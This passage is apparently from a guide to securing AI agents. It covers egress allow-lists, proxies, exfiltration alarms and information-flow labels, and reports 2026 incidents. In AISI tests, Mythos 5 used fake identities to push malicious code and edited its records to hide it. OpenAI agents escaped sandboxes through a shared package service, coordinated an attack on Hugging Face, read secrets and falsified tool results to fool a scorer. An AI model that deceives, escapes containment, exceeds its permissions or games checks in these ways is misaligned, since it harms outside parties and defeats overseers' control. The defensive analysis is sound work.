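When a program on the agent's server tries to open a connection, a firewall compares the destination with a list. A block-list stops connections to known bad addresses and lets everything else through. An allow-list permits only approved destinations. Attackers can rent a new address in minutes, so block-lists are usually out of date. Allow-lists sometimes block a harmless site that nobody thought to include.

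NVIDIA recommends an allow-list limited to the destinations the agent's tasks require, enforced at every network boundary and outside the agent's control. The support agent needs to reach only the ticket system, the customer database and the service that runs its model. If the model follows an injected instruction to send a record to an attacker's website, the firewall blocks the connection.

NVIDIA's testers found that limits on outgoing traffic slowed them down. An unrestricted outgoing connection can give an attacker direct control of the agent's machine, after which the attacker no longer needs to persuade the model. Where the limits were strict, the testers had to keep working through the agent, getting past its output filters and restarting sessions when it began refusing. The network limit therefore gave the model more chances to refuse.

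A filter based on destinations can't distinguish between accounts on the same service, so a company that allows a file-sharing site also allows the attacker's account there. The filter also has to cover the lookups that turn a site's name into a numeric address. In one attack analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a lookup was enough to carry a secret out.

Names can also mislead the people who write the rules, as when Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, attributes one such match to a human mistake, and OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited a real website in an Irregular test for the same reason. A filter that permitted only the exercise's internal addresses would have blocked the real sites whatever their names.

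### A checkpoint for every request

A proxy makes connections on the agent's behalf. If the support agent also needs to check a courier's website for late parcels, it sends its request to the proxy, which checks the request, fetches the page and returns it. The firewall must block every other way out, or the agent could go around the proxy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats egress proxies as part of the reference monitor, so complete mediation applies to them too.

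Most web traffic is encrypted, so a basic proxy reveals little more than which site the agent is contacting. To examine the request, the company has to let the proxy decrypt the traffic and re-encrypt it before sending it on. The proxy can then apply finer rules, such as letting the agent read the courier's pages but not submit forms.

Even a request to read a page can carry data out, so a read-only rule alone does not prevent leaks. The company can also limit what each request contains. If the agent supplies only a 12-digit parcel number and the proxy builds the web address, an agent following an injected instruction can send the courier's site at most 12 digits per request. The proxy could also check that the number belongs to the open ticket, so that the agent could send almost no other data.

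### Noticing a suspicious transfer

Exfiltration monitoring compares an agent's outgoing traffic with what is normal for that agent. Suppose the support agent sends 200 replies a day of about 5 kilobytes each, or 1 megabyte in total, and each customer record is 2 kilobytes. Copying all 100,000 records in a day would send 200 megabytes, 200 times the usual amount, and would trigger an alarm set at twice the normal volume.

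An attacker who knew the threshold could stay under it by taking no more than 500 records a day, but copying the database would then take 200 days. The alarm therefore slows a theft even when it doesn't detect it. It doesn't help when a reply discloses a single address to the wrong person, because that adds perhaps 100 bytes to the day's traffic.

Monitoring software can also search outgoing messages for recognisable content, such as card numbers, but an agent may evade the search by rewriting or encoding the data. The decoy records help because an invented customer in an outgoing message is suspicious even when the message contains little data.

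### Following data from source to destination

Information-flow control limits where data can go after access control has let the agent open a record. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label to anything made from that data. A policy sets where data with each label may go.

At the support desk, the policy could allow data labelled "customer 4821" to leave only in a reply to that customer's verified email address. If an injected instruction makes the agent copy the customer's address into a reply to someone else, the draft carries the label, so the mail tool blocks it. The company does not have to detect the injection or recognise the copied address.

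This works well in ordinary programs, where engineers can follow each value from input to output, but a language model combines everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that, for now, the only safe assumption is that the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. Labels then accumulate until they are useless. If the support agent handled 200 tickets from different customers in one session, its last draft would carry 200 labels, and the policy would not let anyone receive it. Starting a new session for each ticket avoids the problem, but the agent loses what it learned from earlier tickets.

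The paper suggests three lines of research. Labels could record how much information an output contains about each source, instead of only whether the model read that source. Researchers could remove one source and check whether the agent's next action changes. They could also study the model's internal workings to see which inputs it used.

Strict rules can also block legitimate work, such as giving the courier a customer's address to deliver a parcel. Information-flow systems allow for this with two kinds of controlled exception. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive data, and endorsement lets the system treat selected outside text as trusted for one purpose. A signature on a tool's documentation might support an endorsement, but according to the paper, it proves only who wrote the text, not that the text is safe. Someone still has to authorise each type of exception,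 and every exception allows a flow of data that the policy would otherwise block.

### Permitted services that reach the internet

A firewall around the agent does not control what a permitted service does next. If the agent is allowed to contact an internal service that has internet access, it may be able to reach the internet through that service. The firewall's log would show only internal traffic. The package service in the OpenAI tests created this kind of indirect route.

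The support company can look for indirect egress by asking, for each permitted destination, where data could go from there.

| Permitted destination | Where data could go next | Additional limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | By email to any address on a ticket | Send replies only to the verified customer |
| Customer database | Into backups and reports that other people read | Let the agent read one record and write nothing |
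| Model provider | To the provider's servers and logs | Keep secrets out of what the model reads |

Storage that several agents can write to needs the same attention. Agents in separate sandboxes can exchange messages through it, so they are less isolated than they appear. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts such an exchange as a violation of secure information flow even if no data reaches the internet.

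The model provider is the hardest destination to restrict. If the model runs on the provider's servers, everything it reads has to leave the company's network. Running an open-weight model locally removes that connection, but the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones.

Blocking traffic also does not limit what an agent can learn about its surroundings. In an April 2026 test, AISI asked the agent OpenClaw to explore its environment with all outside access blocked except internal proxies to language models. From what it found there, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Such information could help a later attack if it got out through a permitted channel.

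### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests

The most detailed public case of agents with unrestricted outgoing traffic comes from AISI. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It tested seven models in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the providers' safety classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems.

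In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that AISI had not sanctioned.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The figures suggest that Mythos 5 was much more likely to act this way, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent had left in public. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of a clean record over nine runs.

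In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. It also tried to deceive other people and their AI coding tools. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This can't fully explain why agents broke the rules, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

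Clearer instructions would probably have helped but not been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the most serious run in simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that the model received. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25. This instruction was in the summary, and it might work better in the prompt, where an operator would normally put it.

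Other models showed the same behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them. Six of the models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Some newer models appeared to recognise the scenarios as tests, which makes their lower rates of such attempts hard to interpret.

### Three days of activity and one hour of response

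The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from. An agent had been using the network to get around a website's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

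AISI was slow to detect the agents' activity, though it responded quickly once it had. Faster shutdown could have saved at most an hour, whereas monitoring designed for the test might have saved up to three days. AISI did not monitor the agents' actions in real time. Its general monitoring picked up an unusual route out of the network, but much of the agents' activity was on a website that software developers use every day.

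People outside AISI prevented the worst outcome. The maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), shows that the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Within AISI, virtual machines separated the agents from other systems, but no agent tried to break out, so the incident did not test that barrier. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

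Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions. Since the classifiers were also off, he found the attacks unsurprising. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends the experiment as good science but says purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

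Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's NCSC, compares the incident with others from the summer. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin sees the lack of monitoring as the common failure. That is a good reason to monitor, but monitoring would not have been a substitute for closing the connection. A filter that let agents reach only the range and a fixed set of tools would have blocked the attempt on the open-source project without anyone having to notice it.

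AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to limit internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model might exceed its instructions. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and they check that agents can solve the task by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations.

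Some monitors read what the model writes about its actions, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model may write a false justification that makes a harmful action appear acceptable. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents for this reason. Network monitoring does not depend on the model's explanation. The data's destination triggered the alert on 28 July, and would have done so whatever Mythos 5 had written about the people it was targeting.

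### One real alarm in 106

Harmful connections are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical company, agents make 10,000 outgoing connections a day, one of which is harmful. The detector catches 95% of harmful connections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so it raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most one correct one.

On an average day, the detector raises 0.95 real alarms and about 100 false ones, because 1% of 9,999 is roughly 100. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore:

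0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.0094, or about 1 in 106.

At ten minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 17 hours a day investigating. They would soon start to skim, and the real alarm might get no more attention than the others.

Suppose the company draws up an allow-list that covers 9,899 of the harmless connections. The firewall lets these through without an alarm check and blocks the rest, which the detector then examines. The blocked attempts include 100 harmless ones and, if its destination is off the list, the harmful one. The detector raises about one false alarm a day, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or about 49%.

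| Hypothetical arrangement | False alarms per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Detector examines all 10,000 connections | 100 | About 1 in 106 |
| Allow-list in place, harmful destination off the list | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| Allow-list in place, harmful destination on the list | 1 | None |
| No allow-list, but a detector that wrongly flags only 0.01% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

The allow-list improves the alarms as much as cutting the detector's false-alarm rate to a hundredth would. It also blocks the harmful connection, so staff learn of an attempt rather than a loss. But if the harmful connection goes to a permitted service, the detector never examines it. The company should keep some checks on permitted destinations, especially those where strangers can receive data. For the support desk, that means checking the replies it emails.

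Assuming one harmful connection a day is also pessimistic. If there were one a month, only about 1 alarm in 3,200 would be real without the allow-list, and about 1 in 33 with it. An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having if it takes a few minutes to check and the company would lose its customer database by missing a real one.

### From alarm to shutdown

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring prevents harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. Both need a procedure that the company has set in advance. In *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, the Australian government advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. The guidance covers only tests of AI agents' cyber abilities, but a company with a support agent needs the same preparations.

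The alarm should go to a named person on duty, and to a deputy if nobody responds within a few minutes. An alarm sent to a shared mailbox may go unread over a weekend. The person who receives it also needs to know which agent triggered it, which ticket the agent was handling and how to look up the agent's recent actions.

The person on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking the team that runs the support desk. At 200 tickets in an eight-hour day, a mistaken one-hour stop delays about 25 replies. Waiting an hour for permission could do much more harm, since a fast program could copy the whole database in under nine minutes.

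No person can reliably act within nine minutes at any time of day, so software should stop the agent when it detects strong evidence, such as a decoy record in an outgoing message or a sudden transfer of 20 megabytes. Automatic shutdown suits alarms that are rare and reliable. With 100 false alarms a day, the agent would hardly run at all, and someone would soon turn the shutdown off.

To cut off access, staff first block the agent's network connections, which immediately stops data from leaving. They then cancel its credentials and prevent the issuing service from granting new ones. They pause the agent's machine rather than delete it, because its memory and files may show what happened. AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models while it investigated, so that no one could cause the same problem in another test.

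Staff then have to clean up after the agent. In the simulated replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, models that gave up the attack typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. Staff also need to close any outside accounts the agent created, which the company can find only if it has a record of the agent's activity.

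Staff need logs of the network connections, the proxy's decisions, the tool calls, the text the model read and wrote, and the credentials the agent received. These logs should go straight to a separate system that the agent cannot write to, because an agent may alter whatever it can reach, as Mythos 5 did with its public activity. AISI reviewed all 122 runs by automated scanning and expert reading, and so could establish that ten contained unsanctioned actions, including the one that set off the alert.

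The agent's operator also has to contact anyone the agent may have harmed. Martin argues that AISI, not the companies that made the models, was responsible for its agents because it ran the operation. On 3 August, six days after the alert, AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions. OpenAI has since said it will review how it and its testing partners agree on monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and incident notification.

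### Agents that need the web

Strict limits on outgoing traffic can make an agent less useful. A research agent that can visit only ten approved sites will miss most of what its user wants to know, and a coding agent may need a software package that nobody expected it to need. AISI allowed open internet access because it wanted to find out what the models could do with the tools a real attacker would have.

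An agent that needs information from the web does not always need a live connection. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that after a series of incidents, OpenAI decided in October to end internet access for its frontier models during training. The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). A stored copy lets an agent read web pages without contacting any outside person or system. Organisations can do the same with software packages by keeping an approved collection on an internal server, as long as agents cannot make that server fetch anything from the internet.

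OpenAI's decision concerns training, where a page a few weeks old is often recent enough. An agent that books travel or checks today's prices needs the live web. For such work, a company can use two agents, one that reads public sites but can't access customer records, and one that handles the records but can't access the web. The web agent might pass back only a delivery date, in a fixed format that ordinary software checks. An instruction injected into a public page could then produce a wrong date, but the web agent would have no customer data to leak.

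The objection is strongest for agents that must combine private information with open-ended research, such as one that investigates a company's legal dispute. Its search terms alone may reveal something confidential. Filtering, proxies and monitoring can reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it without stopping the work. The support agent is much easier to restrict, because it can do nearly all its work with access to only three or four destinations.

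### The privacy cost of monitoring

A proxy that decrypts traffic can read passwords, private messages and customers' details. Logging that traffic creates another copy of the data the company is trying to protect. If the support desk handles 73,000 tickets a year, each from a different customer, a year of complete logs would contain information about 73,000 of the company's 100,000 customers. An attacker who could not get into the database might try the logs instead.

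The company can avoid much of this by recording less. Destination, time, volume and ticket number are enough to detect a bulk transfer or a connection to an unfamiliar site, and none of them reveals what a customer wrote. Detecting one customer's address in a reply to another requires reading the reply, but software can do that before the reply is sent and keep only the result, unless the reply fails the check and someone needs to see the text.

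Investigators sometimes need the full record. When AISI and Anthropic studied the July incident together, they let a few researchers at each organisation read the complete transcripts and gave a larger group versions with sensitive information removed. The support company could do the same by encrypting full logs, deleting them after 30 days and requiring two people to approve access. At 200 tickets a day, the logs would hold at most 6,000 tickets at a time. But an investigator who learned of a leak after two months would have only the destinations and volumes to work from.

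If the agent shares a proxy with staff, rules meant for the agent could expose private messages that an employee sends to a doctor or a bank. A separate network connection for agents keeps their traffic apart from employees' traffic. It also makes unusual behaviour easier to spot, because a support agent's normal traffic varies far less than a person's.

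## Whether the layers fail separately

The company with the support desk could now have a reference monitor, 15-minute tokens, an allow-list for outgoing traffic and a set of alarms. How well they work together depends on whether they fail independently. Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not change the other's chance of failing. A common cause of failure is a single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a stolen administrator password that gives access to both the firewall and the logs.

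Take three hypothetical layers that each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a common cause defeats all three 5% of the time, while each layer's overall failure rate stays at 10%. In the other 95% of cases, each layer fails on its own about 5.3% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.0501, or about 1 in 20.

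| Hypothetical arrangement, with each layer failing 10% of the time | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three layers, with a common cause 5% of the time | About 1 in 20 |
| Four layers, with a common cause 5% of the time | About 1 in 20 |
| Three layers, with a common cause 1% of the time | About 1 in 93 |

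A fourth independent layer makes a complete failure ten times rarer, but it adds almost nothing if the same common cause defeats it too. Cutting the probability of the common cause from 5% to 1% makes a complete failure more than four times rarer, without making any single layer more reliable.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the common cause, because each layer fails 10% of the time with or without it. Once one layer has failed, the chance that the second also fails is about 53% with the 5% common cause, compared with 10% if the layers are independent. The support company could test for this by giving an engineer full control of the agent's server and checking whether the firewall and the database still block what they should.

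Fixed failure rates describe accidents better than attacks, because an attacker can look for weaknesses the layers share. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an attacker can develop one attack against a model and another against the guard that checks it, then combine them to get past both.

### What the support desk's layers share

Several of the support company's layers rely on the ticket system. The reference monitor uses it to decide which record the agent may open, and the issuing service uses it to decide which token to grant. An intruder who could change the customer named on a ticket would defeat both. If the mail tool also took the customer's address from the ticket, the same intruder could choose where the data went.

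The company could have the monitor confirm the customer's identity with the log-in system and the mail tool take the address from the customer database. An intruder would then have to compromise more than one system. The company should also look for administrator accounts, servers and suppliers that several layers share.

A shared assumption can also make layers fail together. If everyone believes that strangers cannot reach a server, the staff who secure it and the staff who monitor it may both neglect it.

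### One package service inside the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off its safety classifiers and reduced other safeguards, so containment depended heavily on the test environment.

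Each run had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents could fetch software packages from an internal service, and many of them used the same credential for it. The service needed internet access to do its job, and agents could also write to it. They left messages for each other there, and later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues from a security engineer's perspective that this one service broke three parts of the environment's isolation. Runs in separate sandboxes could communicate through it, and it could not distinguish many of them because of the shared credential. More sandboxes of the same kind would not have helped, since they would all have had access to the same service.

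### Three weeks from an alert to an explanation

OpenAI reports that agents were already exchanging messages through the package service and had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed both around that time.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

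Detection worked, but no effective response followed. Scanning is a normal part of a hacking test, so the alert may have seemed less serious than it would have elsewhere. If so, the purpose of the test weakened two layers, because it was also why the classifiers were turned off.

On 4 July, the agents' activity made the package service unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known weak points and restricted the requests that agents could make. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the incident response leaders still did not appreciate its significance.

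Testing resumed on 7 July. The fixes had closed known routes, but runs could still reach a shared service that had internet access. Three early attempts to contact outside addresses had failed on 6 July. By the first minutes of 8 July, agents had found another way out. From 11 to 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, using credentials that users had exposed publicly and flaws in the company's infrastructure.

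OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI had another security alert on 19 July. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Storing such credentials with other secrets gives the layers a common cause of failure, because an intruder who opens the store may also be able to interfere with the alarms.

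On 20 July, 23 days after the June alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident.

### Why the agents joined in

Any of the agents could have refused to take part or tried to alert someone. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that tens of thousands of agents ran in the tests. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

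Many of these agents had started with an impossible task. ExploitGym asks an agent to exploit a specific flaw, but some flaws cannot be exploited as required. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, turned to the package service and found the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks without a safe exit, a problem that contributed to Anthropic's fourth incident.

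At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical. They took part because they expected the results to be useful to everyone on the board and tended to help their peers. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The package service had weakened the models' judgement as well as the network limits, because an agent in a properly separate run would have had no peers to follow.

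According to Axios, only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of no alerts would have been less than 1 in 100,000. Either the true rate was far lower, or the agents' decisions were linked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, and they were reading the same messages. More copies of that model would have been a poor substitute for a different kind of safeguard.

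Earlier containment failures may also have affected the model itself. The research model had trained while the first message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found that in some training tasks the model received rewards after probing parts of its environment it was not supposed to use, and that such probing became more common as training went on. A containment gap during training can therefore make a model more likely to look for gaps later.

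### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were more interested in how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the answers. However, they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, which recorded their reasoning and actions, and reject any answer obtained by cheating.

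Both accounts describe cheating, but the second is more worrying for layered defence because an agent trying to fool a scorer has a reason to interfere with the system that checks its work. An agent that is only looking for an answer may not. Both investigations found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

The accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI says agents tried to manipulate the record of tool calls, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had deliberately produced false tool results. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as altering a log, since a log can accurately record a false result. All the examples were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification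 would have been harder to find.

If an agent takes over the machine that returns its tool results, containment and transcript monitoring can fail together. This matters for any company that monitors agents by reading their transcripts. A network log kept on a separate system does not share this weakness.

The independent assessment has its own limits. It did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

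OpenAI's explanation changed over the summer, as Anthropic's did. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

### Controls that held or limited the damage

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The network layer kept working after the sandbox failed, as an independent layer should, until the agent bypassed it through the package service. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

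At Modal, a cloud platform, an agent took over an application that a customer had left open to the public and gained full control inside that customer's container. Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers remained intact. That is encouraging, but the agent may have had little reason to try to break out, since the container already gave it a useful base.

At Hugging Face, permissions stopped some of the agents' attempts to go further. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a temporary credential for a production machine but could not use it to read the secrets of the wider cluster, a group of machines managed together. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets and verified that its published software was clean.

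The damage was still serious. Agents ran code on 41 production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster. The security company Anzenna points to a connector identity that several clusters shared and that had full administrative rights. An agent that impersonated it gained control of two clusters within one second. Both companies had therefore weakened the separation between systems by giving several of them a common identity.

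Hugging Face detected the intrusion using language models that separate real security signals from daily noise. The connection between several signals revealed the compromise. According to Anzenna, the system correlated the alerts correctly but did not page anyone. The agents had moved through the clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

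Factors other than prevention, detection and response also limited the attack. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because these runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. Runs with larger budgets might have continued longer.

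### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan of action covers its infrastructure, monitoring, model training and incident response. Some changes took effect during the July response, and OpenAI was still developing others when it published the plan in August.

| Failure | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| The package service gave agents an indirect route to the internet | Removed the service from the research environment, and barred high-risk runs from direct or indirect internet access except to a cached service for specific work |
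| Separate runs shared a credential and a place to write | Removed the shared credential from new runs, and began isolating, restricting or replacing shared services |
| Agents escaped their sandboxes, and a compromised system could open new connections to the internet | Required virtual-machine sandboxes, added separate network limits at the sandbox and the cluster, and restricted changes to network boundaries |
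| Staff let a run continue after the June alert | Told staff to pause activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and began defining who makes such decisions |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning concentrated on internal coding work | Extended it to training and evaluation runs, with the most severe alerts paging staff at any hour |
| Shutting down every copy of the research model took days | Began building tools to halt runs by task, agent or type of work |
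| Agents found flaws before OpenAI did | Expanded regular testing of its controls, including attacks by its own models |
| Training rewarded unwanted probing | Expanded training against such behaviour, and set thresholds for intervening in a training run |

The company also tested its production prompts and automated reviewers on the same kinds of behaviour. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools.

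The new network limits at the sandbox and the cluster will add the most protection if different credentials control them and different software enforces them. If one administrator account can change both, an attacker who steals that account can remove both limits. Testing by OpenAI's own models can find flaws quickly, but those models may all miss the same flaws, so human testers and outside companies remain useful.

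OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue. The estimate shows an improvement in detection, but whether better detection would have prevented the breach depends on the new rule for pausing.

That rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning signal, and they then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so on that schedule they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, well before agents read the central store of secrets at 14:43. An hour's delay would still be far too long to stop an agent that can take over two clusters in a second.

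### Whether containment can keep up with the models

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable within six months and, if they have the same motives, will keep looking for holes.

Parts of the July incident support this. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, then found more after OpenAI repaired it. They also broke into Hugging Face, whose production defences were separate from OpenAI's.

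The number of attempts matters as well as their quality. Hugging Face told Fortune that agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the speed with which they replace failed ones. If each of 17,600 independent actions had a 1-in-10,000 chance of opening a way in, for example, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 83%. Agents that share what they learn can do better, because one agent's discovery improves the others' next attempts.

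*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI's controls were incomplete. Blocking direct connections did not achieve complete mediation, because the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf. Agents could also use their access for fetching packages to reach much more of the internet, which violated least privilege. Horatau likewise sees an ordinary failure of design and operations. He points out that browser makers assume a sandbox will eventually fail, so they add other defences to limit the damage.

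The reply explains this incident better than the objection does. The message board required no software flaw, and OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July. A package store with no connection to the internet would have closed the main way out, whatever flaws the store contained.

Still, almost any control looks incomplete after someone has defeated it. The reply is convincing only if engineers can specify in advance what a complete control requires and check that they have built it. The paper argues that explicit policies make this easier, because people can inspect them and analyse them with software. Narrowing the permitted actions also never permits an action that the policy already excluded, if enforcement still works correctly.

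A capable agent will attack that last condition. The paper acknowledges that correct enforcement is hard to build and validate when containment relies on large, general-purpose services. More capable agents are therefore a greater threat to a control that depends on complex software having no undiscovered flaws than to one that removes a connection altogether.

In its report, OpenAI still considers least privilege, isolation and strong authentication essential, but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. It recommends overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, and protecting the controls themselves. Cotra calls for common standards so that developers train models that are no longer motivated to cheat. Better containment would support such training by giving models fewer chances to learn from successful escapes.

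None of the summer's incidents tested strict containment against a model that kept trying to get out, because every environment had some route to the internet. A stronger test would put a capable agent in an environment with no shared place to write and no outside connection, and have staff or software stop the run at the first serious alert. If agents repeatedly escaped, the objection would have much better support.

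## Model judgement and outside controls compared

The support company has two ways to keep its agent from sending one customer's address to another customer. The model can recognise that a reply would disclose the address and decline to write it, or the mail tool can reject any reply that contains the wrong customer's data. The two safeguards use different information and fail in different circumstances.

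A reviewing model, a second model that judges the agent's actions before they run, falls between the agent's own judgement and fixed outside controls. The agent can't overrule the reviewer, but the reviewer can misjudge, so its results are better evidence about model judgement than about fixed rules.

### Five points of difference

A model can judge the purpose of a request from context that a reference monitor doesn't use. If a ticket asks for the delivery address on an account, the model can read the message and notice that the writer sounds like the customer's former partner. The reference monitor has only the operation, the record number and the ticket, and it allows the read if the numbers match. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a better rule is hard to write because the meaning of words such as "harmful" and "sensitive" depends on context in ways that formal policy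 languages cannot express.

A model's training affects only the agents that run on that model, while a rule in the company's database applies to the support agent, an outsider's agent and a careless employee. But the rule protects only that database. A well-trained model may also avoid harming other people's systems, which the company's rules don't cover.

A model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. A rule enforced outside the model produces the same result every time until someone finds a flaw in the software that enforces it, after which it may fail every time.

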